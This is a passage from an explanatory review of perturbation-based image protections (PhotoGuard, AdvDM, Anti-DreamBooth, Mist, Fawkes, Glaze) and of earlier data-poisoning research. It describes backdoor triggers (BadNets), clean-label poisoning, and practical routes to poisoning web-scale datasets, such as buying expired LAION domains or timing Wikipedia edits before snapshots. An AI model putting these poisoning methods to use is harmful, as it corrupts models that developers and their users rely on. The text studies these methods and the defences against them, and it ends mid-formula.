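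In Kos and colleagues' MNIST experiments, which were not designed to compare generators with classifiers, the classifier was easier to fool than the generator that shared its encoder. The classifier gave the target label to every altered digit, but many of the digits did not decode into the target. The successful perturbations were also fairly large. Matching latents on MNIST took a root-mean-square change of 0.105, compared with about 0.06 for the classifier attacks by Szegedy's group, though on different networks. All these experiments used small images and simple autoencoders (Tabacof and colleagues used 20 latent numbers per digit), so they are only a rough guide to Stable Diffusion.

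### Two routes into a latent diffusion model

An encoder attack carries the latent-matching idea over to diffusion models. It looks for the perturbation that minimises

‖E(x + δ) − zₜₐᵣ‖², with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where E is the encoder and zₜₐᵣ is a latent of the attacker's choice, such as that of a plain grey square. PGD can solve this without ever running the denoiser. Glaze takes this route too, with a target picture in a different style.

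A denoiser attack uses the loss on which the generator was trained. It looks for the perturbation that maximises the average, over random noise n and noise strength t, of

‖n − n̂(zₜ, t, c)‖², with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here n̂ is again the denoiser's prediction of the noise, and c is the caption. The noisy latent now comes from the perturbed image:

zₜ = √ᾱₜ · E(x + δ) + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · n

As the noise gets stronger, ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. When it is 0.25, the formula halves the latent, including any change the perturbation made to it. That change almost disappears at the strongest noise levels, so the perturbation has to act mainly at the weaker ones. Each step of PGD draws new noise and a new noise strength, computes the error, and follows the slopes back through the denoiser and the encoder to the pixels.

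### PhotoGuard

*Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) introduces PhotoGuard, a tool meant to stop people from downloading a photograph and using a diffusion model to put the person in it into a false scene. PhotoGuard offers two attacks, each using 200 steps of PGD and a budget of 16 levels out of 255, twice the usual limit in classifier research. One is the encoder attack described above, which can target, for example, the latent of a grey image.

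As the researchers expected, the generator still followed the prompt after the encoder attack. In their main example, someone uses the prompt "two men in a wedding" to edit a photograph of two men watching tennis. The edited picture had visible flaws, but the men still wore wedding suits.

PhotoGuard's other attack also runs the denoiser, but it targets the finished picture instead of the noise-prediction error. It minimises

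‖f(x + δ) − xₜₐᵣ‖²

where f is the entire editing process, prompt included, and xₜₐᵣ is a picture such as a grey square. An edit takes 100 denoising steps in their set-up. Computing slopes through all of them needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte processor had, so they used only a few. In the tennis example, this attack removed the wedding suits as well.

The researchers made 60 edits in Stable Diffusion 1.5, each both with and without protection, starting from the same random noise. They compared each pair of edits on six measures, including FID and structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures.

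| Change to the photograph | FID | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of the same strength | 82.6 | 0.75 |
| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 0.58 |
| Attack on the whole editing process | 167.6 | 0.50 |

The second attack produced the larger difference on all six measures. It also reduced the CLIP similarity between the edited pictures and their prompts.

These measures show how much the edit changed, but a changed edit has not necessarily failed. Someone who wants a fake wedding photograph may be just as happy with a different one. For each photograph, Salman and colleagues also chose starting noise that gave a realistic edit of the unprotected version. This favours the unprotected photograph, because almost any change to the input could spoil a hand-picked result. The comparison with random noise partly guards against this bias.

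PhotoGuard's developers did not expect it to keep working on later models. They proposed that the companies that build generators supply the perturbations and train each new model to respond to the old ones. Without such help, an image owner needs the model's parameters to compute the slopes. *MIRAGE* (2026), a proposal for protecting photographs against editing, notes that most of the strongest editing models are available only through an online interface.

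### AdvDM

Liang and his co-authors designed AdvDM to stop people from imitating paintings through textual inversion. Textual inversion adds a new "word" for use in prompts without changing the generator itself. The word is a list of numbers. A program searches for the list that, when used in place of a word in the caption, gives the lowest noise-prediction error on a handful of pictures. The user can then put the new word into any prompt.

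In AdvDM, an adversarial example for a diffusion model is a slightly altered image to which the model assigns the lowest possible probability. Nobody can compute this probability directly, so Liang's group instead raised the training loss, which is an upper bound on the probability's negative logarithm. This gives the denoiser attack described above. Raising an upper bound does not guarantee that the quantity beneath it rises too, so the substitution is justified mostly by its success in experiments.

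The main experiment used 1,000 photographs each of cats, sheep and aeroplanes. Forty steps of PGD changed each pixel value by at most 8 levels. Textual inversion then learned a word from each group of five photographs, and the model generated 50 pictures from that word. For aeroplanes, the perturbations raised the FID between generated pictures and real photographs from 39 to 170.

In a smaller test on aeroplanes, the effect grew with the budget. At 2 levels the FID hardly changed, although precision fell from 0.66 to 0.30. At 4 levels the FID more than doubled, from 54 to 117, and at 32 levels it reached 240. More steps also strengthened the effect, but with diminishing returns. Going from 40 to 1,000 steps raised the FID from 186 to 212 and the time per image from 6 seconds to nearly 3 minutes.

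Art styles were the reason for the project, but Liang and colleagues showed examples for them instead of scores. They took 20 paintings by each of 10 artists and displayed style transfers that looked quite unlike the artists' work. The evidence that AdvDM stops a model from learning objects is therefore stronger than the evidence that it stops a model from learning a style.

### When fine-tuning changes the model

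AdvDM computes its perturbation on a fixed model. This suits textual inversion, which leaves the generator unchanged, but other methods change the generator. DreamBooth, for example, fine-tunes it on a few photographs of a person with captions such as "a photo of sks person", where "sks" is a rare string that the model learns to associate with that person. During this training, the model can also learn to predict the noise added to the perturbed photographs, which reduces the error that the perturbation caused.

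Van Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, addressed this by including the fine-tuning in the objective. They look for perturbations that maximise

L(θ\*, x), where θ\* is the θ that minimises L(θ, x + δ)

Here L is the training loss and θ\* stands for the parameters of a model fine-tuned on the perturbed photographs. (DreamBooth's full loss has an extra term that keeps the model's general idea of a person intact.) The aim is for this model to do badly on the clean photographs. An exact solution would mean repeating the fine-tuning for every candidate perturbation, so they alternate between the two tasks:

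1. Copy a surrogate model and fine-tune the copy on clean photographs of the person.
2. Run PGD to raise the copy's noise-prediction error on the photographs that need protection.
3. Fine-tune the surrogate itself on the perturbed photographs.
4. Repeat from step 1.

The tests covered 50 people from each of two face datasets, with four protected photographs per person. For one dataset, VGGFace2, a face detector found no face in 63 per cent of the generated pictures, compared with 7 per cent without protection. When it did find one, a face-recognition network scored its similarity to the real person at 0.33 on average, compared with 0.63 without protection. In a study, 40 participants judged on average 4.72 of every 6 pictures to be of good quality without protection and 0.42 with it. The number they thought showed the right person fell from 3.70 to 1.16.

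The method did less well on CelebA-HQ, the other dataset, where the detector failed on 31 per cent of pictures. A simpler version, which fine-tunes the surrogate once on clean photographs, did slightly better there (34 per cent) than the alternating one. Van Le and colleagues prefer the alternating version, but its advantage on VGGFace2 was small. They also tried steering the model towards a chosen picture instead of raising its error. This gave almost no protection, although encoder attacks work well with a target.

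Perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 protected about as well when the attacker fine-tuned version 2.1, which is encouraging, though the two versions are closely related. A greater weakness is that all the photographs need protection. When two of the four were unprotected, the detector failed on 29 per cent of pictures. When three were unprotected, it failed on 8 per cent, about the same as with no protection. Many people already have more than three unprotected photographs online.

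### Mist, and whether the encoder is the weaker part

Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, combined the two routes in the hope that one perturbation would work against textual inversion, DreamBooth and direct editing. Mist maximises the average of

w · ‖n − n̂(zₜ, t, c)‖² − ‖E(y) − E(x + δ)‖

where y is a target picture and w sets how much the denoiser's error counts relative to the distance between latents. The budget is 17 levels. Liang and Wu also ran the two parts separately, on paintings by Van Gogh, which makes Mist a useful comparison of the encoder and the denoiser as targets. The table gives FID (higher means more disruption) and precision (lower means more disruption) for 50 generated pictures per case.

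| Perturbation | Textual inversion: FID | Precision | DreamBooth: FID | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 238 | 0.90 | 274 | 0.88 |
| Encoder only | 419 | 0.04 | 393 | 0.26 |
| Denoiser only | 466 | 0.02 | 376 | 0.38 |
| Both, w = 1,000 | 454 | 0.02 | 429 | 0.04 |
| Both, w = 10,000 (the default) | 371 | 0.22 | 445 | 0.10 |

The denoiser attack worked slightly better against textual inversion, and the encoder attack slightly better against DreamBooth. Cropping and enlarging the paintings before training widened both gaps. Against DreamBooth, the encoder perturbation then limited precision to 0.58, but precision with the denoiser perturbation rose to 0.96, higher than for unprotected paintings.

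Liang and Wu explain the DreamBooth result by noting that DreamBooth changes the denoiser, so an attack computed on the old denoiser loses some of its force. DreamBooth normally leaves the encoder unchanged, because retraining it could alter the latent space on which the rest of the model depends. Liang and Wu also suggest that the encoder is vulnerable because it compresses the image so heavily.

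This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a small sample. With 50 pictures per case, the difference between 0.26 and 0.38 is six pictures, and all of them come from one painter's work. FID is also unreliable for so few images, which may be why even unprotected paintings score above 230. The effect of w is erratic, and Liang and Wu suspect that the two parts of the objective interfere with each other.

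The choice of target also mattered. In a DreamBooth test of the encoder attack, FID across four targets ranged from 326 for a black picture to 498 for a high-contrast photograph of a building. This suggests that the plain targets used in PhotoGuard's examples may not be the best choice. Liang and Wu's own target, a dense pattern of the word "MIST", had the second-highest FID (393) and, like the other patterned target, lost less of its effect after cropping.

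Other comparisons of the encoder and denoiser routes are also inconclusive. In the textual inversion tests for AdvDM, which attacks through the denoiser, AdvDM did better on FID (186 against 175 for an encoder attack, where higher is stronger), but the encoder attack did better on precision (0.023 against 0.037, where lower is stronger). Liang's group judged by eye that the encoder attack mainly added noise to the background, while AdvDM damaged shapes and colours. In PhotoGuard's tests, the attack through the denoiser was clearly stronger, though it had a different objective.

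The strongest reasons to consider the encoder the weaker part are practical. Attacking it takes less compute, since a single pass replaces many denoising steps, and it usually stays the same when someone fine-tunes the model. The measurements do not show that the encoder is more sensitive than the denoiser to a perturbation of a given size. This would be hard to establish, because a perturbation can reach the denoiser only by changing the encoder's output, and that change may account for much of a denoiser attack's effect.

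### Do protected images really disrupt editing?

Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* that these perturbations can even help the person editing the image. They tested PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without fine-tuning. They measured how well each edited image matched its prompt using two scores, CLIP-S and PAC-S++, which both compare images and text with CLIP-type networks.

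For PhotoGuard, the researchers used Flickr8k, a set of about 8,000 captioned photographs. A language model wrote two new prompts for each photograph, and the researchers checked them by hand. One prompt stayed close to the original caption, changing a girl in a pink dress entering a wooden cabin into a boy in a blue shirt entering a brick house. The other described something unrelated, such as two cats on a couch. The researchers also asked for changes of style, using photographs from a second set, Flickr1024, for PhotoGuard and paintings for Mist and Glaze. The table shows how often the edit of the protected image matched the prompt at least as well as the edit of the original.

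| Protection and task | CLIP-S | PAC-S++ |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, close prompt | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| PhotoGuard, unrelated prompt | 61.5% | 67.8% |
| PhotoGuard, change of style | 77.5% | 68.4% |
| Mist, change of style | 54.2% | 56.9% |
| Glaze, change of style | 54.1% | 56.9% |

Tang and colleagues explain this by how diffusion models edit images. The program adds noise to the image's latent, and the denoiser removes it under the guidance of the prompt. A perturbation makes the latent noisier, so the denoiser has more to replace, and the prompt has more influence on the result. To test this, they swapped PhotoGuard's perturbation for random noise with a standard deviation of 5 levels. The edited images again matched the prompts better on average, for both kinds of prompt and on both scores.

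A perturbation with no effect on prompt matching would score about 50 per cent in the table. Mist and Glaze score close to that, which suggests that they made little difference to the edits rather than improved them. This is not very surprising for Glaze, which is meant to interfere with fine-tuning, but Liang and Wu presented Mist as a protection against direct editing. PhotoGuard's results, especially for changes of style, are better evidence that a perturbation can improve an edit.

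How bad this is for PhotoGuard depends on what counts as protection. Tang and colleagues say that an edit succeeds if it follows the prompt and keeps some of the original content, but their scores measure only the match with the prompt. Suppose someone asks the model to turn the photograph of the girl into two cats on a couch. If the perturbation makes the model fail to preserve the girl and the cabin, the model can draw the cats more freely and the score goes up, but the photograph's owner might be satisfied. The argument is weaker for style changes, where the editor wants to keep the scene, and the examples that Tang and colleagues show do keep it.

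Tang and colleagues' results also conflict less with Salman's than they first appear to. Salman's group expected the model to still follow the prompt under the encoder attack, and reported lower prompt similarity only for the attack on the whole editing process. Tang and colleagues do not specify which of the two attacks they ran. Salman's group also mostly had the model repaint part of a photograph around a preserved face, while Tang's had it redraw the whole picture. Testing both attacks on both tasks, with separate scores for realism, prompt matching and preserved content, would show how much disagreement remains when the attack and task are the same.

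In Tang's experiments, the protected pictures were edited by a standard model with default settings, with no attempt to remove the perturbations. This is about the least effort an editor could make. Zhang and colleagues found in their survey that researchers still test most protections mainly against opponents who adapt little or not at all. PhotoGuard's benefit was already in doubt under those conditions.

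## How did researchers corrupt models through training images before Glaze?

Glaze and Nightshade poison a model's training data, whereas protecting a photograph against editing involves misleading a model that is already trained. By 2023 researchers had been studying poisoning for more than a decade, mostly on classifiers. Early attacks used wrong labels, which anyone checking the data could notice. Later attacks kept the labels correct and changed only the pixels.

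### Wrong labels and hidden triggers

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, tried to damage a classifier as much as possible by adding a single image to its training data. They used a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, which in their test drew a flat boundary between two classes. They trained it on 100 MNIST digits to tell, for example, 7s from 1s. They then took another 7, labelled it "1" and optimised its pixels. The damage appears only after retraining, so they had to calculate how changing a pixel would shift the trained boundary. This is possible because a support vector machine's boundary moves smoothly when a training image changes. Their program repeatedly changed the pixels slightly to increase the classifier's loss on 500 other digits, retraining the classifier after each change.

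In the examples they show, the error rate rose from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. The lower figures already include the effect of the wrong label, so the increase comes from the changed pixels. But the attacker has to know the training data, or have similar data, and the classifier's owner is likely to notice such a large drop in accuracy.

A backdoor is harder to notice because the model makes the mistake the attacker chose only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, added copies of MNIST digits to the training set, each with a small bright mark in the corner and labelled as the next digit up. The trained network misread 0.48 per cent of unmarked digits, compared with 0.50 per cent for a network trained without the marked copies, but it labelled more than 99 per cent of marked digits as the next digit up. The attack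 still worked when marked copies made up only 10 per cent of the training set.

In a test on traffic signs, their networks classified more than 90 per cent of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. The backdoor partly survived when the researchers retrained the last layers on clean images of Swedish signs. Stickers lowered the retrained network's accuracy from 74.9 to 61.6 per cent.

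Gu and his co-authors considered a customer who pays a dishonest company to train a network, so their attacker controls both the labels and the training settings. Someone who only posts pictures online controls neither, and usually can't add a trigger to the pictures the model is later given.

### Correct labels and colliding features

Clean-label poisoning works without that control. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, wanted a classifier to misread one particular photograph, the target t, without altering the photograph or any label. Suppose the target shows a fish and the attacker wants the classifier to call it a dog. The attacker starts from an ordinary photograph of a dog, the base image b, and looks for the image x that minimises

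‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β · ‖x − b‖²

where f(x) stands for the features in the last layer before the label scores. The first term is small when the image has nearly the same features as the fish. The second is small when its pixels are close to those of the dog, and β sets how much that counts. The program alternates between a gradient step that moves the features towards the fish's and a step that pulls the pixels back towards the dog's. The result, called the poison, looks like a dog but collides with the fish in feature space.

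If the victim keeps the feature extractor fixed and retrains only the last layer, the attack works like this:

1. The attacker puts the poison online, where someone collecting training data finds it and correctly labels it "dog".
2. The feature extractor places the poison among the fish, next to the target, so the existing classifier would call it a fish.
3. Training treats this as an error and changes the last layer's weights until the poison is on the dog side of the boundary.
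4. The target has almost the same features as the poison, so it usually ends up on the dog side too. It isn't in the training set, so nothing in training corrects the mistake.

After retraining, the classifier gives the target the same label as the poison because their features are close. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Suppose a positive score means "dog", the weight vector has Euclidean length 0.5 after retraining, and the poison scores 3. Shafahi and his co-authors tried to bring the poison within 3 units of the target in feature space, which was the smallest distance between any two training images. At that distance, the two scores can differ by at most 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The target therefore scores at least 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and the classifier labels it a dog.

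They tested this with Inception-v3 as a fixed feature extractor and a training set of 900 dog images, 900 fish images and one poisoned image. They repeated the attack for each of 1,099 test photographs, and it succeeded every time, with a median confidence of 99.6 per cent in the wrong label. Accuracy on the test photographs fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5 per cent. The poisoned image rotated the decision boundary by an average of 23 degrees, but in a space of 2,048 dimensions this left nearly all the other dogs and fish on the correct side. The success rate was also 100 per cent when they limited the change in each colour value to 2 levels out of 255.

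This test was favourable to the attack because the last layer had more weights (2,048) than training images (1,801), so it could fit every image exactly, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues say that one shouldn't generally expect a perfect success rate.

A single poisoned image failed when the researchers retrained all the layers of a small CIFAR-10 network. They had altered an image of a frog so that its features in the network resembled those of an aeroplane, but after retraining, its features were back among those of other frogs and the decision boundary had hardly moved. The poisoned image exploits flaws in the feature extractor, and training on it with its correct label repairs those flaws, much as adversarial training does.

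To prevent this, they used 50 poisons, about 0.1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set, made from different base images, and blended a faint copy of the target into each at 30 per cent opacity. The network could no longer easily separate the target from the poisons, so retraining moved the target's features into the wrong class along with theirs. The network then classified a chosen bird as a dog about 60 per cent of the time. When they used frog images to attack aeroplanes, the success rate was 53 per cent for random targets and 70 per cent for those the network had been least sure of. A 30 per cent overlay is a much larger change than 2 levels, although it is often hard to recognise in pictures of 32 by 32 pixels.

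Clean-label poisoning is therefore much easier when the feature extractor stays fixed. This helps Glaze, because fine-tuning an image generator usually leaves the encoder unchanged. The attacker also has to know or guess which feature extractor the victim uses. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) addresses this with poisons designed to transfer to classifiers the attacker doesn't know.

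### Imitating the effect of a wrong label

Poisoning a network that someone trains from scratch is harder still, because there is no finished feature extractor to attack. The attacker has to choose pixels that will cause the desired mistake once training ends. Computing exactly how small pixel changes affect that outcome would mean working backwards through every training step, which is impractical for a deep network. *MetaPoison* (2020) approximates the calculation by looking only a few steps ahead, and reports the first clean-label attack to succeed on deep networks trained from random starting values. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), Geiping, Fowl and colleagues estimate that the MetaPoison attack took as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training set.

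Their own method is much cheaper. Suppose an attacker wants a network to label one photograph of an otter "labrador". The obvious way would be to add the otter to the training set with that label, but a clean-label attacker can't do this. Instead, the attacker alters pictures of labradors so that they change the network's parameters in the same direction as the mislabelled otter would. For this, Geiping and colleagues minimise

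1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

Here g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters for the otter wrongly labeled as a labrador, and g_p is the sum of the gradients for the altered labradors with their correct label. The expression is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. If the victim's training gradient points even partly in the direction of g_t, and the steps are small enough, every step also makes the network slightly more likely to label the otter a labrador.

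Ideally the gradients would match at every stage of the victim's training, but the attacker can't arrange that. Geiping and colleagues align them on one network that they have already trained, and rely on the effect carrying over to a newly trained one. They randomly shift, crop and mirror the pictures at each step so that the perturbation also works when the victim does the same. On ImageNet, they changed the label that a ResNet-34 classifier gave a single photograph by altering 0.1 per cent of the training images, roughly 1,300 pictures, by less than 8 levels.

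Strong differential privacy was the only existing defence the researchers found to help, and it helped only partly. This training method limits how much the model depends on any individual example. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), altering a few examples therefore has little effect on the result.

### Images that teach a model nothing

Some researchers tried to make pictures useless for training instead of using them to plant a mistake in the model. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang et al., 2021) does this with error-minimising noise. Unlike an ordinary adversarial perturbation, this noise lowers the training loss, so a network can fit the pictures by relying on the noise and learn little about what they show. Ideally, a network trained on such pictures would do no better than random guessing on ordinary ones. The owner adds the noise once, before uploading the pictures.

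*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) showed that ordinary adversarial examples can work even better than error-minimising noise. The researchers perturbed photographs of the people they wanted to protect so that a face recogniser mistook them for other people, but kept the correct names as labels. A network trained on these photographs learns to link the names with the wrong patterns, much as the networks in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment learned from mislabelled pictures. With perturbations limited to 8 levels, the trained network identified the protected people correctly 8 per cent of the time, half the rate with error-minimising noise.

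According to *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025), later work has extended the idea to text, medical images and music. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023) questions whether the protection lasts. Even if it does, an unlearnable picture only keeps its own content out of the model, so a developer with enough other pictures of dogs can still train a model to recognise dogs.

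### Fawkes

*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020), from the group that later built Glaze and Nightshade, applied feature collision to face recognition. It aimed to stop companies such as Clearview AI, which had collected more than 3 billion photographs from the web, from recognising people without their consent. Fawkes had to work on any future photograph of its user, whereas earlier clean-label attacks changed the label a model gave to one preselected image and transferred between models only about 30 per cent of the time.

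The program first picks another person whose face looks very different to a feature extractor Φ. It pairs each of the user's photographs x with a photograph x_T of that person, and looks for the perturbation, or cloak, that minimises

Dist(Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ)) + λ · max(|δ| − ρ, 0)

The first term is the Euclidean distance between the two sets of features. In the second, |δ| is the visible change, measured by a score based on structural similarity (0 for identical pictures). The penalty applies only when the change exceeds the budget ρ, usually 0.007. Each photograph gets its own cloak.

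Suppose Alice posts only cloaked photographs, and a company collects them, labels them "Alice" and trains a recogniser on them. The recogniser identifies these photographs correctly, so the company has no reason to be suspicious. But it associates Alice with the wrong part of feature space. An ordinary street-camera picture of her has her real features, and no picture labelled "Alice" is near them, so the recogniser identifies her as the person whose features are closest. The database doesn't have to include the person whose features the cloaks imitate, but it does have to include enough other people. Protection was 68 per cent with two people in the database and over 99 per cent with more than six.

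When Fawkes and the recogniser used the same feature extractor, the recogniser misidentified the protected person in every ordinary photograph. Cloaks worked less well when the extractors differed. Shan and colleagues therefore computed the cloaks on adversarially trained extractors, which are more resistant to perturbations. A cloak that changes the features one of these extractors computes is more likely to change those computed by other extractors. Protection then reached at least 95 per cent for every combination of four extractors and two face datasets.

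They also tried commercial services, training each one on 50 photographs of one of the researchers and testing it on 32 more. Ordinary cloaks gave 100 per cent protection against Microsoft's service, 34 per cent against Amazon's and none against Face++, a Chinese service. Cloaks made with the adversarially trained extractor gave 100 per cent protection against all three. The test involved only one person, so it is weak evidence of how reliable the protection would be for others.

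Uncloaked photographs seriously weakened protection, which fell below 39 per cent when they made up more than 15 per cent of a person's training pictures. Shan and colleagues suggested creating a second account under another name, with pictures altered to have the user's real features. A recogniser that associates those features with the other name is less likely to return the user's name. This kept protection above 87 per cent when fewer than 31 per cent of the user's pictures were uncloaked.

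Blurring, noise and JPEG compression did not remove the protection without making the recogniser worse at identifying everybody else. Protection fell to 64 per cent against a recogniser with much more adversarial training than Fawkes's extractor, although a more visible cloak restored it to 100 per cent. Shan and colleagues acknowledged that someone might later find a way around the cloaks, which would leave pictures already online unprotected.

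### The model trainer moves last

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that this limitation is fatal. Someone attacking a finished classifier can adapt to the defence its owner has chosen, but a Fawkes user has to publish the pictures first. A company that has saved them can train on them years later, with methods that didn't exist when the user chose the cloak. A better cloak protects only new pictures, and the company can still use the old ones because a face changes slowly. The original cloak would therefore have to work against every future model for as long as the person remains recognisable from the old pictures.

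They tested two versions of Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, which other researchers had released in January 2021. They used over 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each run they cloaked all of one celebrity's training pictures, and the recogniser matched each new picture to the training picture with the closest features. Against WebFace, an ordinary recogniser, the tools raised the error rate for the protected celebrities from 8 per cent to between 55 and 77 per cent.

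A company that knows about the tools can respond at once. Anyone can run Fawkes or LowKey, so the researchers used them to cloak pictures of half the celebrities, then retrained WebFace to give the right name to both the original and the cloaked versions. Protected people were then no harder to recognise than anybody else. This is easier than adversarial training, because the cloaks are fixed and can't adapt to the new model. The researchers also trained a detector that found cloaked pictures with 99.8 per cent precision and recall. A company could use it to discard cloaked pictures of a person if it also had uncloaked ones.

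A company can also wait for a recogniser that the cloaks don't fool. The original Fawkes, released in July 2020, substantially raised the error rate only for WebFace, the model it used to compute its cloaks. The 2021 update worked on several established recognisers but failed on MagFace, a newer one published a month before the update. Switching to the update did not help people who had already posted pictures with the old cloaks. When half of a person's pictures had old cloaks and half had new ones, a recogniser that the new cloaks alone could fool completely had an error rate of only 6 per cent.

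These results are much worse than those in the Fawkes paper, even though the original version failed against a recogniser with the same type of network and training data as one of Shan and colleagues' extractors. The matching method may explain part of the difference. In most of their tests, Shan and colleagues trained a new final layer to assign names, while in the main tests Radiya-Dixit looked for the closest picture.

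The evidence against LowKey is weaker. LowKey worked on all the established recognisers, including MagFace, and failed only on a version of CLIP that Radiya-Dixit's group had itself adapted to faces. CLIP appeared in the same month as LowKey, so this result shows that a different kind of model can resist the cloaks, not that they became less effective over time. The researchers also note that CLIP remains vulnerable to adversarial examples, so someone could design cloaks for it, but the new cloaks would protect only pictures not yet posted.

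The argument about the order of moves doesn't depend on these models, and it applies to artwork as well as faces because a scraper can save either. It implies that a company willing to store the pictures and keep trying can expect to succeed eventually, but it doesn't establish how many companies will make the effort or how much a delay helps the person in the picture. For faces, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that most people had uncloaked pictures online before such tools existed, and that even one uncloaked picture greatly reduces the protection. They recommend legislation instead.

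### Getting poisoned images into large datasets

Most of these researchers assumed that the attacker's images would end up in the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, is distributed as a list of web addresses and captions, so everyone who uses it has to download the images again. Some of the addresses are on domains whose owners have stopped paying for them, and anyone can buy those domains and serve different images from the old addresses.

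At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, by buying expired domains for $60 a year. Carlini's team bought a few such domains for each of ten datasets to see whether anyone was still downloading the images. They served no images, but in six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

An attacker who buys a domain can change the images but not the captions, so the team tested whether changing images alone could corrupt a model. They replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, choosing ones whose captions suited the attack and whose domains would have cost at most $1,000 in total, and trained a CLIP model on the altered dataset. The model gave a chosen picture the intended wrong label in 60 per cent of cases. With the same number of images, they could make Stable Diffusion's safety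 filter flag a chosen harmless picture as unsafe more than 90 per cent of the time. A thousand images are 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, a far smaller share than in *BadNets* or *Witches' Brew*. But each attack affected only one picture, and the replacement images did not have to look unaltered.

Wikipedia is vulnerable in another way, because many text datasets use copies of it saved on a predictable schedule. Someone who edits an article just before it is copied can get the change into the saved version, even if a volunteer soon reverts it. The team estimated that this could work for 6.5 per cent of English articles if nobody blocked or slowed the attacker.

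The researchers looked for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison LAION-400M or an older dataset, CC3M, and found none. They then asked the maintainers to publish a cryptographic hash of every image, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Six datasets, including LAION-400M, now do so, and the most popular download program can check the hashes. Three large datasets were still released without hashes after the paper first appeared.

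Checking hashes also rejects harmless pictures, because website owners often resize or recompress them for ordinary reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million. It also wouldn't catch pictures that artists alter with Glaze or Nightshade before publishing, because the hash would match the altered picture.

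## How does Glaze make a model learn the wrong style?

Copying one illustrator's style takes far fewer pictures than a web-scale dataset contains. In the first well-known case, in 2022, a Reddit user fine-tuned an image generator on the work of the American illustrator Hollie Mengert and shared the model online. Shan and colleagues designed Glaze to make this kind of fine-tuning fail. They assume that the person doing it, whom they call a mimic, knows about Glaze and has an open base model, copies of the artist's works and plenty of computing power. They also assume that the artist has a laptop and a public encoder such as the one in Stable Diffusion.

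Mimics can copy some styles without any fine-tuning. A base model can follow the prompt "a painting in the style of Greg Rutkowski" because its training data contained many of Rutkowski's pictures with his name in the captions. Glaze can't change what a model has already learned from unaltered pictures. It is meant for the many artists whose style a mimic can copy only by fine-tuning a model on their work.

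### Why face cloaks fail on paintings

Shan and colleagues compared Glaze with three other tools, which they adapted for art. In Fawkes, their earlier tool for faces, they replaced the face recogniser with Glaze's encoder and used a random work by another artist as the target. LowKey pushes features away from the original in any direction, and their version of PhotoGuard shrinks all the features towards zero. Every tool used the same encoder and the same LPIPS limit. Fawkes did best of the three, but only 41.0 per cent of the artists who judged the results considered its protection successful, compared with about 93 per cent for Glaze.

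A face recogniser's features mostly describe identity, whereas those of a generator's encoder describe the objects, their positions, the colours and the style. An unrelated painting differs from the artist's in all of these respects, so a cloak that imitates it uses much of its perturbation budget to make, say, a mountain resemble a vase of flowers, even though the artist only wants to stop the mimic from copying the style.

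As a rough example, suppose the budget lets a cloak move a painting's latent a distance of 10 in any direction, and style accounts for a quarter of the squared distance between this painting and an unrelated one. Moving the latent straight towards the unrelated painting then changes the style by only 10 × √0.25 = 5. If the target differed from the painting only in style, the full 10 would go into changing the style.

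Ideally the cloak would change only the features that represent style, but nobody knows how to pick them out of a latent's 16,384 numbers. These features probably also vary between styles. Shan and colleagues suggest that impressionism depends more on colour and cubism more on shape. Glaze avoids the problem by copying the painting in another style and using the copy as the target. The copy shows the same objects in the same places, so most of the difference between its features and the original's comes from style.

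The comparison with Fawkes supports this idea, but style transfer may not explain the whole gap, because Glaze also picks its target style more carefully than the adapted Fawkes did.

### One painting, step by step

The Glaze website gives the example of a realistic charcoal portrait. After Glaze alters it, a model might detect the abstract style of Jackson Pollock in it.

Glaze first chooses a target style. For each candidate, it takes a few pictures in that style, computes their features and averages them to find the style's centre in feature space. It finds the centre of the artist's own work in the same way and ranks the candidates by their distance from it. It then picks one at random from those between the 50th and 75th percentiles. The tests used 1,119 candidates, such as "Impressionism painting by Monet", so about 280 fell in that range.

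The lower limit excludes styles too close to make a visible difference. If Glaze cloaked an impressionist's work as fauvism, an untrained viewer might not notice any change in the mimic's pictures. The upper limit presumably excludes styles too distant for Glaze to approach within its perturbation budget. Suppose Glaze randomly picks Pollock's style.

Next, Glaze gives Stable Diffusion the portrait and a prompt that describes the target style. Stable Diffusion returns a copy with the same head in the same pose, but painted in drips and splashes. The artist never publishes this copy.

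The program then looks for the cloak δ that minimises

‖Φ(Ω(x, T)) − Φ(x + δ)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x, x + δ) − p, 0)

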